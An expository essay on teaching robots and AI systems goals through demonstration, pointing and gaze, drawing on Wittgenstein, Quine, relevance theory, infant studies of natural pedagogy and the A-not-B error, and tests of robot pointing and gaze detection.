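# Teaching AI What We Want by Demonstration and Pointing

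## Showing, telling and rewarding

People can convey a goal to an AI system by writing it down, by rewarding or rating what the system does, or by showing what they mean through performing the task, pointing at things or looking at them. Philosophers, psychologists and robot engineers have all studied showing, mostly with different vocabularies, so it helps to define the terms using one household chore as an example.

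Suppose a robot has to learn to clear a table after dinner, and its owner wants the eight dishes in the dishwasher and the vase of flowers left where it is. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, fine-tuned a model for this kind of job, which restaurants call table bussing. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

She could write "clear the table", but that puts the vase at risk, so she adds "but leave the vase". Then she thinks of the candle, the unfinished glass of wine and the child's drawing under one of the plates. Each addition covers only a case she happened to foresee.

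She could instead score the robot's own attempts. Scores, rewards, punishments and preference ratings all count as evaluative feedback. Engineers often represent the goal behind them as a reward function, a rule $R(s,a)$ that assigns a number to each state $s$ or action $a$. Training then pushes the robot towards behaviour that earns a high total. The result is a policy, a rule that determines what the robot does in each situation. If the reward function gives one point for every object that leaves the table, the owner's preferred outcome earns eight points, and the outcome where the vase leaves too earns nine.

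Or she could clear the table herself while the robot's cameras record her. A demonstration is a performance of a task, live or recorded, that a learner is meant to learn from. *LACY* (2025), a paper on robot manipulation, gives a typical formal definition, in which a demonstration is a triplet $(o, l, a)$ of a camera image, a description of the task in words and an action. The policy learned from many such triplets maps an image and an instruction to an action.

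Fidelity is how closely the learner's behaviour in new situations matches what the teacher intended. The situations must be new because a robot that repeats the demonstrated movements at the same table, with the same objects on it, has not shown that it learned the teacher's intention. Those movements may be wrong when something else is on the table, such as a cake.

In practice, teachers mix these methods. Physical Intelligence (2025) compares robot training to learning to assemble boxes, where a teacher shows the technique and corrects the learner's mistakes, and then the learner practises. According to the company, many of the impressive robot results of the preceding year used only demonstrations, which get a robot to succeed about half the time. That figure measures skill as much as intent, because a robot that drops every second plate may still have learned the right goal.

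### Ostensive definition

Ostension means openly drawing someone's attention to something in order to communicate about it, for example by pointing to it or holding it up. An ostensive definition teaches a word or concept this way. The teacher shows the learner an example and leaves them to generalise from it.

*Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) gives the classic account of how teaching by pointing goes wrong, arguing that "an ostensive definition can be variously interpreted in every case." In one example, someone points to two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". Wittgenstein grants that this definition is perfectly exact, but the learner may think "two" is the name of that particular group of nuts. A learner who is told a proper name for the group may equally well take it for a numeral.

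An extra word can make pointing less ambiguous. "This number is called 'two'" rules out reading "two" as a name, and Wittgenstein agrees that such additions sometimes prevent a misunderstanding. But the learner must already understand the word "number", which somebody also had to explain. Similarly, an owner who tells her robot "this is what to do with dirty dishes" helps it only if it has some understanding of what "dirty" means.

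Wittgenstein considers the objection that a learner needs no prior language, only a correct guess about whether the teacher is pointing to the shape, the colour or the number. He replies by asking how anyone points to a thing's shape as opposed to its colour. The teacher may trace the outline with a finger, or squint to blur the colour, but a learner who sees all this can still take the word differently. How the learner takes it depends on the surrounding circumstances, including what the learner can already do. For example, a learner must already know what a piece in a game is for "This is the king" to explain something about chess rather than just label a bit of wood.

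Much of the understanding that seems to come from the gesture therefore comes from prior training. Wittgenstein remarks that the same pointing combined with different training would have produced a quite different understanding. He adds that a learner's use of a word shows how the learner understood its definition. Similarly, the robot's behavior shows how it understood what it was shown, so any test of fidelity needs a table that the robot has not seen before.

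Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, made the problem harder with the story of a linguist who has no interpreter and no dictionary. A rabbit scurries by, a speaker of the unknown language says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit". The word might instead mean "animal" or "white". The linguist can deal with those rivals by asking "Gavagai?" in varied situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. (He first has to work out which replies mean yes and no. Quine has him repeat the speaker's own remarks and see which reply he regularly gets.)

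Some rival translations pass every such test. "Gavagai" might apply to brief temporal stages of rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, to the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, or to rabbithood. Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to all of these. The linguist might tell them apart by asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?", but would first have to translate the local words for sameness and number, and those translations are open to the same doubt.

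Someone teaching a robot should worry about this less than the example's fame suggests. A robot that took "plate" to mean "undetached plate part", and adjusted its counting to match, would carry the same objects to the same dishwasher. The harmful readings are those that agree with the intended one in every case the teacher showed but differ from it in later ones.

The essay *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* gives a simple example of this. A learner grows up in a place where all the dogs are small and black and nothing else of that size is black. The rule "small and black" identifies dogs there without error. Elsewhere, it wrongly includes black rocks and excludes white poodles. The essay claims, without an experiment, that neural networks typically learn rules of this sort and that this is why they fail outside the setting of their training data.

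Showing, telling and rewarding are all prone to underdetermination, where the evidence given to the learner fits more than one goal. In the case of telling, Plato allegedly defined humans as featherless bipeds, and Diogenes answered with a plucked chicken. In the case of rewarding, managers whose target is the total weight of nails their factory produces can meet it by making each nail heavier. Underdetermination also affects inverse reinforcement learning, which mathematically infers a reward function from observed behaviour, but it is not a special weakness of showing. A fair comparison would measure how many harmful interpretations each method leaves open for the same effort by the teacher.

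### What an open signal adds

People do learn from pointing, so something must narrow down what a gesture could mean. According to relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out in 1986, this is partly because the person pointing signals openly. In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) argue that a communicator provides evidence of what she means and the audience infers her meaning from it. They reject the view that a sender encodes a message and a receiver decodes it with an identical copy of the code.

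Wilson and Sperber give the example of a guest with an empty glass. A guest who quietly leaves it where the host will see it, hoping for another drink, intends to affect the host's thoughts but gives no evidence of that intention, so they do not count this as ostensive communication. A guest who waves the glass at the host has both an informative intention (to let the host know something) and a communicative intention (to let the host know that the guest is trying to inform him). In teaching, ostensive cues such as eye contact or calling the learner's name serve the same purpose as the wave, because they signal that what follows is meant for the learner.

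A host who merely happens to notice the guest's glass can conclude that the guest might like a drink, but if the guest waves it, the host can conclude that the guest would like one. Attention takes effort, so a person who openly asks for it implies that the effort will be worthwhile. Wilson and Sperber call this a presumption of optimal relevance. The audience may assume that the signal is relevant enough to be worth processing, and that it is the most relevant signal the communicator was able and willing to produce. In their technical sense, an input is more relevant if it yields more worthwhile conclusions, and less relevant if those conclusions take more effort to reach. The audience considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that meets these expectations.

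Omissions become informative too. Someone who says "I have already written a third of the paper" conveys that she has written only a third, because a person who had written two thirds would normally say so. Similarly, if the owner looks into a robot's camera, picks up the plates and reaches carefully around the vase, a robot that assumes relevance can conclude that she is leaving the vase on purpose. A robot that just happens to see her working has less reason to conclude this, since she may be about to come back for the vase.

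This doesn't give an engineer a formula to use. Wilson and Sperber deliberately keep relevance comparative and doubt that people compute numbers for it. The procedure also depends on the right interpretation coming to mind early, which is reasonable to expect between two people with similar minds and a shared kitchen. If a robot found an odd interpretation easiest to reach, it would stop there.

Psychologists disagree about how much mind-reading this takes. Forgács (2024), in *Meaning as mentalization*, points out that relevance theory treats reasoning about a partner's mental states as optional, and argues that understanding a speaker is fundamentally a matter of attributing content to the speaker's mind. Natural pedagogy, Csibra and Gergely's theory that human infants are prepared to recognise teaching and to treat its content as general knowledge, requires only cues that an infant can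 perceive directly. If such cues are enough, a good detector of eye contact might help a robot learn a great deal from its teacher, but if Forgács is right, the robot needs a model of the teacher's mind.

### Demonstration is not ostension

A waiter recorded by a security camera as he clears tables gives a demonstration to anyone who later learns from the recording, even though he is addressing nobody. An owner who taps a plate and says "that one first" is using ostension, or pointing, without performing any of the task. Pointing can also accompany a written instruction.

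Showing and telling can both be ostensive. In relevance theory, speech is ostensive because a speaker openly asks for attention. *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* (Sperber and Wilson, 2015) places showing and telling on a continuum according to where the evidence comes from. A railway official who answers "12.48" gives the passenger only his word. A woman who points to a clock when asked the time offers the clock as evidence, so nobody has to trust her. Many cases mix the two. A man who answers an invitation to play squash by displaying a bandaged leg relies partly on the bandage and partly on the fact that he is displaying it.

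Sperber and Wilson's example of a person who opens a champagne bottle to show how it works comes closest to robot teaching. She makes each movement stand out so that the viewer can follow, and she may be left-handed, but the viewer should copy neither the emphasis nor the choice of hand. The openness of ostension helps a learner see the point, but it also makes the performance untypical of the action it is meant to teach. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's actions without inferring a goal, so it cannot by itself leave out the added emphasis. Sperber and Wilson also note that people often demonstrate an action because no clear verbal description is available, which may be the best general argument for showing.

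Some psychological evidence suggests that learning by watching and learning by instruction work differently. Frith (2008), in *Social cognition*, reports experiments on fear by Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues. People who watched someone else receive a painful shock whenever a blue square appeared learned to fear the square, even when the experimenters masked it so that the watchers could not report seeing it. People who were only told about the shock showed no such response to an unseen square. Frith concludes that instruction works only if the learner recognises a signal as a signal, while observation can work through simple conditioning. His claim about instruction rests on one study, which used verbal instruction. The result is a reason to study observation and instruction separately, but it does not show what eye contact or pointing adds to a demonstration.

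Much research tests only one of the two. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes the usual training data for vision-language-action models (VLAs), the neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Each recorded performance combines demonstration with telling: it contains what the cameras saw, the sequence of actions, and a written instruction that states the goal. The format doesn't mark which movements the demonstrator exaggerated for the learner's benefit, or what she deliberately left alone. When a VLA does well after such training, the success is due to showing and telling together, and it is not evidence for or against ostensive cues. To test those cues, an experimenter would have to vary them while keeping the performance the same.

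### Where intent gets lost

Between the owner's wish and the robot's behaviour, intent can go missing in three places.

A robot may not notice that someone is teaching it. It then treats the person's careful detour around the vase as an accident, and the slow, exaggerated lift as the normal way to pick up a plate. A robot may also make the opposite mistake and treat everything the person does as part of the lesson, so that if the person checks a phone between plates, the robot will learn to do that too.

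A learner that does notice may still infer the wrong goal, as with the small black dogs. Even a written label does not always prevent this. The descriptions in *LACY* identify where an object should go either absolutely or relative to another object, depending on the distances involved. "On the left of the table" and "next to the cup" can describe the same movement, but if somebody moves the cup, they may ​refer to different places.

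Finally, the learner may know the right goal and not adopt it. Wilson and Sperber distinguish understanding from believing. An audience understands once it recognises what the communicator wants to convey, but whether it then believes the message depends on trust. They are writing about beliefs, so applying the distinction to goals extends their point, but the champagne bottle example supports this. The performance is enough to show that a bottle *can* be opened this way but, as Sperber and Wilson observe, not that it *should* be. Goals involve "should", so even a clear demonstration cannot by itself make a learner pursue what it has understood. Whether a machine does so depends on whether training ties its information about the teacher's wishes to its policy. A system might describe those wishes accurately while its policy serves some other end.

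These failures can look identical, because the vase ends up in the dishwasher each time, but they need different repairs. A clearer signal helps a robot that missed the lesson, and more varied examples help one that drew the wrong conclusion from it. Neither helps a robot that understood the lesson and put the vase in the dishwasher anyway.

Whether showing conveys human intent more faithfully than telling or rewarding therefore depends on what happens at each of these places. Does an open signal help a machine recognise teaching? Does a demonstration, with or without that signal, leave fewer harmful interpretations than a sentence or a score that takes the teacher as much effort? Does a goal learned this way govern what the system does at a table the teacher never showed it?

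## How infants recognise teaching, and how they misread it

Psychologists have studied for more than two decades whether open signals help a learner recognise teaching, mostly by testing infants. Infants suit the question because nobody can tell them in words that a lesson is about to start. Much of this research tests Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy.

According to the theory, an infant registers that someone is addressing it when an adult looks it in the eye, says its name, or talks to it in the high, exaggerated speech that people use with babies. The infant then expects the adult to indicate something, so it looks where the adult looks or points. It assumes that what it learns there applies generally. If the adult drinks from a cup, the infant learns what cups are for, rather than what this person did with this cup.

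Csibra argues in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy* that infants can recognise that somebody is communicating with them before they know what the message is. He proposes that they do this by decoding a few specialised signals, which would require much less of a learner than the process relevance theory describes.

### Following a gaze

Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020), in *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, cite evidence that newborns two to five days old can tell a direct gaze from an averted one. But they could do this without understanding that the gaze is meant for them.

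Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, showed six-month-olds videos of an actor turning towards one of two objects, and tracked the infants' eyes. The infants looked at the same object as the actor if the actor had first looked straight at them or greeted them in infant-directed speech. They did not do so when an eye-catching animation over the actor's face replaced the greeting. Csibra and Gergely concluded that ostensive cues such as these make gaze following possible early in life.

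An animation that covers a face is a poor substitute for eye contact, though. It may draw attention away from the person, and its sudden disappearance may confuse the infant just as the actor turns. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) raised both worries in *Is ostension any more than attention?* and filmed a better comparison. In some clips the actor looked down and "shivered", moving her head slightly and rapidly from side to side, which attracts attention without addressing anyone. In others she looked into the camera, nodded with her eyes lowered, nodded while looking into the camera, or did nothing. She then turned to one of two toys. Twenty-two six-month-olds saw four clips of each kind.

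The infants followed the actor's gaze after she made eye contact, and about as well after she shivered. They did not follow it when she had done nothing beforehand, and in those clips they also looked at her head for less time, about 1.2 seconds compared with about 1.5 in the others. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that eye contact works simply by attracting attention to a person, and that "one of the central pillars of natural pedagogy is false."

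That is a strong conclusion to draw from 22 infants. The p-values for eye contact and shivering were 0.022 and 0.027 on one-tailed tests, which is significant but leaves little margin. The result for clips that combined eye contact with nodding just missed significance. This is a problem for both theories, because those clips were ostensive and also held the infants' attention longest.

Later experiments have not settled the matter. Ishikawa and colleagues describe a study in Vanuatu that reproduced Senju and Csibra's result with infants of five to seven months, which suggests that the effect does not depend entirely on Western parenting. They also describe a follow-up from the group behind the shivering experiment that contradicts both sides. In it, six-month-olds followed the actor's gaze equally well whether the actor had first made eye contact, shivered or done neither. In another study,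 of ten-month-olds, eye contact raised the infants' heart rates, and only eye contact led them to follow the actor's gaze more often than chance. The infants looked at the actor's face for the same length of time in every condition, so looking time may be a poor measure of how engaged an infant is.

Ishikawa and colleagues built a simulation that might explain why laboratories disagree. The simulated infant chooses between following an adult's gaze and looking at one of two objects at random. After each trial it updates the value $Q$ of the option it chose:

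$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + \alpha S\,(R\,P\,C - Q_t)$$

Here $R$ is a reward of 1 for looking at the same object as the adult. $P$ is the chance of earning it, which is 1 for following the gaze and 0.5 for looking at random. The learning rate $\alpha$ is small (0.005). $S$ is the infant's internal state, from inattentive (0) to highly attentive (1), and $C$ is the strength of the adult's communicative cue, from 0.5 to 1.5. In the version the researchers consider most plausible, a strong cue also raises $S$.

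In that version the values levelled off after about 1,750 trials, and from then on the simulated infant followed the adult's gaze about 75% of the time, with or without a cue. If real infants learn this way, eye contact speeds up the learning of gaze following but matters much less later, so infants with different histories could give different results in the same experiment. But the researchers built the reward and the effect of the cue into the model, so the simulation shows only that such a mechanism could produce the pattern, not that infants have it.

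### Learning from a new kind of pointer

Infants can look in the right place without learning anything there. In *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy*, Wu, Tummeltshammer and colleagues (2014) separated looking from learning using a flashing red square. Earlier work had shown that such a square attracts eight-month-olds' gaze but does not teach them which object appears where.

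The infants watched a screen with an empty frame in each corner. On each trial, two identical animated objects, such as two cats that made a "bloop" sound, appeared in diagonally opposite corners, and the red square flashed around one of them. Later, the frames stayed empty and only the sound played. An infant who had learned from the square would look at the corner where it had flashed.

For sixteen infants, each training trial began with a woman looking at them and saying "Hi baby, look at this!" She never turned her face towards a corner. Another sixteen saw no face, and seventeen saw a clip of *Sesame Street* puppets talking to each other. In the second half of the experiment, all three groups saw new objects with only the flashing square.

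During the silent-frame tests, infants who had seen the face spent 41% of their looking time on the correct corner and 16% on the corner where the identical, unmarked object had been. Random looking would give 25% for each of the four corners. In the second half, without the face, the figures were 47% and 20%. For infants who never saw the face, they were 27% and 16% in the first half, and 26% and 25% in the second. The puppet group's results fell in between. Those infants remembered something about where the objects had been and where the square had flashed, but they did not reliably connect the two.

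This is better evidence against the plain-attention account than the gaze-following experiments provide. While the square was flashing, all three groups looked at the marked object for about the same total time, so the group that saw the face learned more from a similar amount of looking. But the friendly woman and the two puppets differed in more than whom they addressed, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the voices, the number of characters and the use of a real person could all have mattered. The evidence is also weaker because the difference between the three groups was not significant in the second half (p = 0.073), which is where infants would show that they had learned to use the square by itself.

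### What infants remember from a lesson

Natural pedagogy's boldest claim is that infants take what they are taught as general knowledge. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) tested this through infants' memory for objects in *Communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*. They reasoned that an object's appearance helps an infant recognise it, or others of its kind, later, while its position is usually temporary. An infant who expects to be taught should therefore remember what the object looked like, even if it forgets where the object was.

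In some videos, a woman made eye contact with nine-month-olds, waved and spoke to them, then pointed at a new object. In others, she reached for the object without addressing the infant. After a short delay, the video showed the same object in the same place, the same object in a new place, or a different object. Infants tend to look longer at things that violate their expectations, so a long look at a new object or location suggests that they remembered the original. Infants whom the woman had addressed looked longest when the object was different, while those who had watched her reach looked longest when it had moved.

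Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results, which Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues (2023) review in *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding*. A Japanese team replaced the videos with a live adult who used only her gaze. After eye contact the infants noticed a new object but not a new position, as Yoon and colleagues would predict, while without eye contact they noticed both. In *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues tried twice to reproduce the effect with videos much like the originals, and failed. In one experiment the infants noticed a new object whether or not anyone had addressed them, and in the other they showed no preference.

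Thiele and colleagues then ran their own preregistered test. Thirty-six German nine-month-olds saw an adult look at an object. Before and after, the adult either made eye contact or looked off to the side. When a different object then appeared, the infants looked at the screen for an average of 4.7 seconds after eye contact and 3.9 seconds without it. The overall test for this measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.05002), but the duration of the infants' first look at the object gave a much clearer result in the same direction.

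Eye contact made no difference to how the infants reacted when the object had moved. The experiment therefore supports half of the original claim. Eye contact seems to strengthen memory for what an object looks like, but in this experiment it did not weaken memory for where the object was.

The second experiment is harder to explain with natural pedagogy. Another 36 infants watched two adults who never looked at them. The infants looked at a different object for 5.0 seconds when the adults had made eye contact with each other and 4.0 seconds when they hadn't, nearly the same as in the first experiment. If infants remember an object in the same way whether someone is teaching them or two other people are sharing it, being addressed can't be what produces the effect.

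The benefit of eye contact also appears at some ages and not at others. *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues* (Michel and Thiele, 2025) compiled experiments that used a simpler test, in which infants who remember an object prefer to look at a new one. In one laboratory's series, eye contact improved memory at about seven, nine and eighteen months, but not at five or fourteen. In another laboratory, eye contact, the infant's name and infant-directed speech together made no difference to infants of nine to ten months.

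Even if the memory effect were perfectly reliable, it would not show that infants generalise. An infant can remember what a particular toy looked like without concluding anything about toys of that kind. To show generalisation, an experimenter has to give infants a new example and see what they do with it.

Eye contact may also help people remember actions, which is closer to what a robot has to learn, though this evidence comes from adults. *The effect of ostensive communication on immediate and delayed memory* (Galusca, Papeo and Bonatti, 2025) describes an experiment in which 37 adults watched videos of a woman making meaningless movements with unfamiliar objects. Some saw her glance into the camera as she worked, and others saw her glance down at the table. When asked to reproduce the movements immediately afterwards, those who had received eye contact matched 48% of them to the right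 object, compared with 30% for the others. A week later, the figures were 28% and 17%.

In a second experiment, the woman used familiar objects, such as a key and a stapler. This time, eye contact did not improve memory of strange new movements, and people reproduced the objects' ordinary uses less often after eye contact (roughly 50%, compared with 70% without it). Galusca and colleagues suggest that looking meaningfully at someone while showing them how to turn a key is odd and violates the expectation of relevance. They had no neutral condition, so they could not tell whether eye contact hurt or its absence helped.

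They also argue that eye contact did more than raise attention in the first experiment, because it did not help people remember which of two boxes the woman put each object in. But both groups were only guessing about the boxes, so the task may have been too hard to reveal a benefit.

### Copying an odd action

An infant who recognises a lesson must still decide which parts of it to copy. In the best-known experiment on this, an adult leans forward and switches on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. In Andrew Meltzoff's original version (1988), eight of twelve 14-month-olds who saw this used their own foreheads when given the lamp a week later, while no infant who hadn't seen it did.

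Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) asked why an infant would copy an adult's head-touch when a hand would work. The adult demonstrated the action either with her hands resting free on the table or with both hands holding a blanket around herself, pretending to be cold. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants copied the head-touch, compared with 21% when they were occupied. The researchers inferred that infants judge whether an action is rational. An adult who could have used her hands must have had a reason to use her head, so the head is worth trying. When her hands were occupied, she had no choice, so an infant whose own hands are free can ignore the head-touch.

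If this is right, 14-month-olds separate the goal from the means and copy the means only if the demonstrator seems to have chosen it, which behaviour cloning cannot do.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, noticed that the blanket also makes the adult look strange, and an infant staring at it may miss what she does with her head. They repeated the original conditions and got similar results, with 71% of infants copying her when her hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. They then let another group get used to the blanket. The adult wrapped herself in it at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball by kicking. When she later touched the lamp with her head, her hands still occupied, 73% of these infants copied her.

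The rational account predicts the opposite, since these infants had even more opportunity to see that she could not use her hands. A final condition gives the distraction account weaker support. The adult's hands were free, but two boxes with red smiley faces stood on the table, and 53% of the infants copied her. That is lower than 71%, as the distraction account predicts, but the difference was not significant with about 15 infants in each group.

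Another rival explanation is that infants copy more readily when the adult's posture matches what their own bodies would do. Markus Paulus and colleagues, including Bekkering from the original team, proposed this, pointing out that infants have to put their hands on the table to lean forward safely. In one of their tests, a large button held the blanket closed, so the adult's hands were free but hidden, and few infants copied her.

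Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that infants may not know what a button does, and so may have assumed the hidden hands were holding the blanket. The posture account is also hard to reconcile with the fact that infants who had got used to the blanket copied an adult whose hands were nowhere near the table.

In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) report two studies with 63 children. When the adult's hands were visible, 46% copied the head-touch, and the same share did when a blanket covered her hands. The adult did not shiver or say she was cold, though, so the children had less reason to think she needed to hold the blanket.

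Heimann and colleagues also describe a later study in which Király, Csibra and Gergely reproduced the original difference but found it much weaker when the adult neither looked at the infant nor spoke to it. Those researchers now explain the head-touch partly through natural pedagogy. On this view, infants copy a puzzling action because somebody is openly showing it to them.

The percentages of infants who copied the head-touch in each study were:

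| Study and condition | Hands free | Hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 69% | 21% |
| Király, Csibra and Gergely | 65% | 24% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert and colleagues, infants used to the blanket | – | 73% |
| Beisert and colleagues, smiley faces on the table | 53% | – |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46% | 46% |

The original difference is therefore real under the original conditions, but it is fragile, and reasoning about the adult's choices is not the best explanation for it. The 73% result seems to me the most informative in the table, because it is the one for which the rational and distraction accounts clearly predict different outcomes.

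In the experiments by Beisert and colleagues, every infant also touched the lamp with its hands, so the infants who copied the odd action had not mistaken it for the only way to turn on the light.

### When "here" becomes "always here"

The clearest evidence that infants can misread a lesson comes from a game Jean Piaget devised to study what infants know about hidden objects. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. Then the adult hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. Infants of about eight to ten months often keep searching at A, a mistake psychologists call the A-not-B error.

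Piaget thought such infants have only a fragile understanding that objects continue to exist out of sight. But eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong hiding place, as if they knew where it should have been. Other psychologists attribute the error to weak memory combined with a strong habit of reaching to A, and infants make more errors when they have to wait before searching. However, weak memory cannot fully explain the error, because infants sometimes reach for A even when the toy is lying uncovered at B.

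Topál and colleagues (2008) proposed that the adult misleads the infant by being friendly. Experimenters usually make eye contact, smile and talk to the infant while they hide the toy. An infant prepared for teaching might take this as a lesson, and understand "toys like this belong here" when the adult means "the toy is here now". If so, the infant can know where the toy went and still look where it has learned such toys belong.

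To test this, they varied the adult's behaviour. When she communicated with the infants in the usual way, 81% made the error, compared with 48% when she sat sideways and did not communicate, and 41% when she hid behind a curtain and the infants saw only the objects moving.

Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, point out that the infants may have been guessing in the conditions that produced the two lower figures. With two hiding places, an infant who searches at random will be wrong half the time. An adult who sits sideways and ignores a baby is behaving strangely, which may have distracted or upset the infants. If so, the drop from 81% would reflect their confusion and would be little evidence that they had stopped misreading a lesson.

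Dunn and Bremner kept the friendly adult and changed only where she looked. Forty-eight nine-month-olds first found the toy at A over five trials. The adult then hid it at B while looking straight ahead, at B or at A, with sixteen infants in each group. On the first B trial, 13 infants searched wrongly when she looked straight ahead, 10 when she looked at B, and 12 when she looked at A.

Those differences are small, but the infants differed more in how long they persisted in the error. They made an average of 2.75 errors when the adult looked straight ahead, 1.31 when she looked at B and 3.0 when she looked at A. When she looked at B, the infants who went wrong corrected themselves sooner, so the infants in that group were not just guessing.

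The infants also looked to the adult after searching in the wrong place, most often when she had been looking there. Dunn and Bremner take this as a sign that the infants expected the toy to be where they searched. When the adult looked at A and an infant found the toy at B anyway, the infant often looked up at her, perhaps surprised that she had been unhelpful. In the other two groups, no infant looked up after a correct search.

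This is good evidence that infants consult the adult during the game. It is weaker evidence for the misreading that Topál and colleagues proposed, because an adult who looks at B shows the infant the answer, and any infant who follows a gaze would benefit. Even with that help, most infants got the first trial wrong. Dunn and Bremner conclude that social cues are one of several influences, along with memory and the habit of reaching to A.

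Dogs make the same error. Topál and colleagues (2009) reported that dogs searched in the wrong place more often when a person communicated with them while hiding a ball, and stopped making the error when no person was present and a transparent string moved the ball. In *Social Interaction with an "Unidentified Moving Object" Elicits A-Not-B Error*, Gergely, Compton and colleagues (2016) replaced the person with a remote-controlled car. This Gergely is not the one who co-authored the theory of natural pedagogy. For some dogs, the car spent two minutes responding to the dog's attention by fetching a ball out of a cage. For others, it just drove in circles. A third group played ball with a person.

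Each partner then hid a ball behind one of two screens, twice at A, twice at B and then once more at A. Both cars behaved identically at this stage, beeping to attract the dog's attention. Each group had 16 dogs. In the group with a human partner, 14 dogs found the ball both times at A and then made at least one error at B, compared with 11 for the helpful car and 5 for the unresponsive one. Two minutes of useful behaviour had apparently given a car with no face or voice some influence over where the dogs searched. But on the first B trial, the difference between the cars was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

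The dogs may have made the error without learning a general fact about balls. In this version, the partner stopped at A and called for attention before carrying the ball on to B. Earlier research suggests that this extra stop is important for producing the error in dogs, and that dogs may search at A out of a kind of obedience, because it is the first place the partner drew attention to. Infants could make the same error for a different reason, because they conclude that toys belong at A.

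### What a robot designer can use

A robot's designer does not have to settle whether infants respond to being addressed or just to anything that catches their attention, but does have to choose which of these the robot will respond to. If the robot learned from whatever caught its attention, it would treat every fork its owner dropped as a lesson. Waiting for its name or a look into the camera would prevent this, and would also let it tell which parts of a long recording the owner meant as instruction. This is worth trying because eye contact often helped in the infant experiments and seldom did harm.

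These findings also suggest that a robot could mistake a one-off action for a general lesson. The owner might look into the robot's camera, say its name and move the vase to the sideboard so that she can wipe the table. If the robot treats everything she openly shows it as general, it will carry the vase to the sideboard every evening. The robot can infer from eye contact that a lesson is meant for it, but not how long the lesson applies. The owner has to make that clear separately, for instance by saying "just for tonight".

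Repeating the demonstration would not necessarily help. Infants in the A-not-B game see the toy go to the same place several times before it moves, but this could mean either that the toy belongs there or that it just happened to be there each time. The robot would learn more if the circumstances varied between demonstrations.

A designer could also reasonably let a robot learn from lessons meant for someone else. The infants who watched two adults share an object remembered it just as well as the infants an adult addressed directly. A robot that treated only direct eye contact as a sign of teaching would not learn from an owner showing her child how to load the dishwasher.

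A machine won't necessarily respond to these signals as an infant does. By six months an infant has spent most of its waking life with people whose gaze led to food, toys and comfort, and it may have been born with a preference for eyes. A vision-language-action model receives eye contact as a patch of pixels. Unless training makes that patch useful for predicting what to do, we shouldn't expect the model to treat the next movement differently.

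Infants respond differently to a gaze depending on who is looking. Michel and Thiele cite an experiment in which twelve-month-olds remembered objects better after a human had looked at them, but not after a robot had. A robot's response to its owner will likewise depend on what it has learned about her or what its designer has built in.

Most of these experiments also measure where infants look or search, rather than whether they learn a goal. The head-touch experiments come closest to measuring goal learning, but they gave infants the same lamp used in the demonstration. An experiment that measured fidelity would have to give them a different lamp, preferably one they could not switch on with their foreheads.

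## Pointing and gaze as instructions to robots

A vision-language-action model normally receives its instructions in words. An owner who wants her robot to take a particular plate might find it easier to point at the plate or look at it than to describe it. Infants start to follow an adult's gaze within their first year, but engineers have to build this ability into a robot step by step, and each step can go wrong.

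### From a hand to a target

First, software finds the person in the camera image and marks the positions of the joints. In *LEGS-POMDP*, He, Tellex and Liu (2026) ran a widely used program on a public collection of images of people pointing, and it found the person 92.6% of the time. In *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sassali and Pieters (2025) tested their own system and found that when the left arm passed in front of a resting right hand, the software misplaced the right wrist. The system then registered "ghost" gestures from the right hand, which was not pointing at anything.

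Next, the robot estimates a direction by drawing a line through parts of the person's body, and the result depends on which parts it uses. In the test by He and colleagues, a line from the eye through the wrist missed the target by an average of 24.4°, and one from the shoulder through the wrist by 17.0°. The smallest error, 14.4°, came from averaging the lines from the eye, shoulder and elbow and treating the average as the axis of a cone. At a distance of two metres, that error is about half a metre.

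The robot then has to work out where the line lands. Sassali and Pieters extend the line from the shoulder $P_s$ through the wrist $P_w$ until it meets the tabletop:

$$P = P_s + t\,(P_w - P_s)$$

Here $t$ is the value at which the point $P$ lies on the table. The only tester, who was right-handed, missed targets on the table by 3.0–3.3 cm with the right hand and 6.4–6.7 cm with the left.

Their system picks the object nearest to the estimated landing point. With four bolts at least 20 cm apart, it always picked the right one. With the bolts only 2 cm apart, it still picked two of them correctly from left-handed pointing, but only because the estimates overshot toward those two and no other object lay beyond them. A crowded table would have other objects there, which the system could pick by mistake.

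Gaze adds the problem of converting between viewpoints, because eye-tracking glasses record what the wearer sees and the robot stands somewhere else. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the object the wearer is looking at in the glasses' image, compares its visual features with those of every object in the robot's image, and chooses the closest match. This needs no calibration, but it relies on the objects looking different. The similar objects in the experiments, such as a croissant and a cream bun, still differed in some way. If the wearer looked at one of two identical white plates, the method would have little basis for choosing between them.

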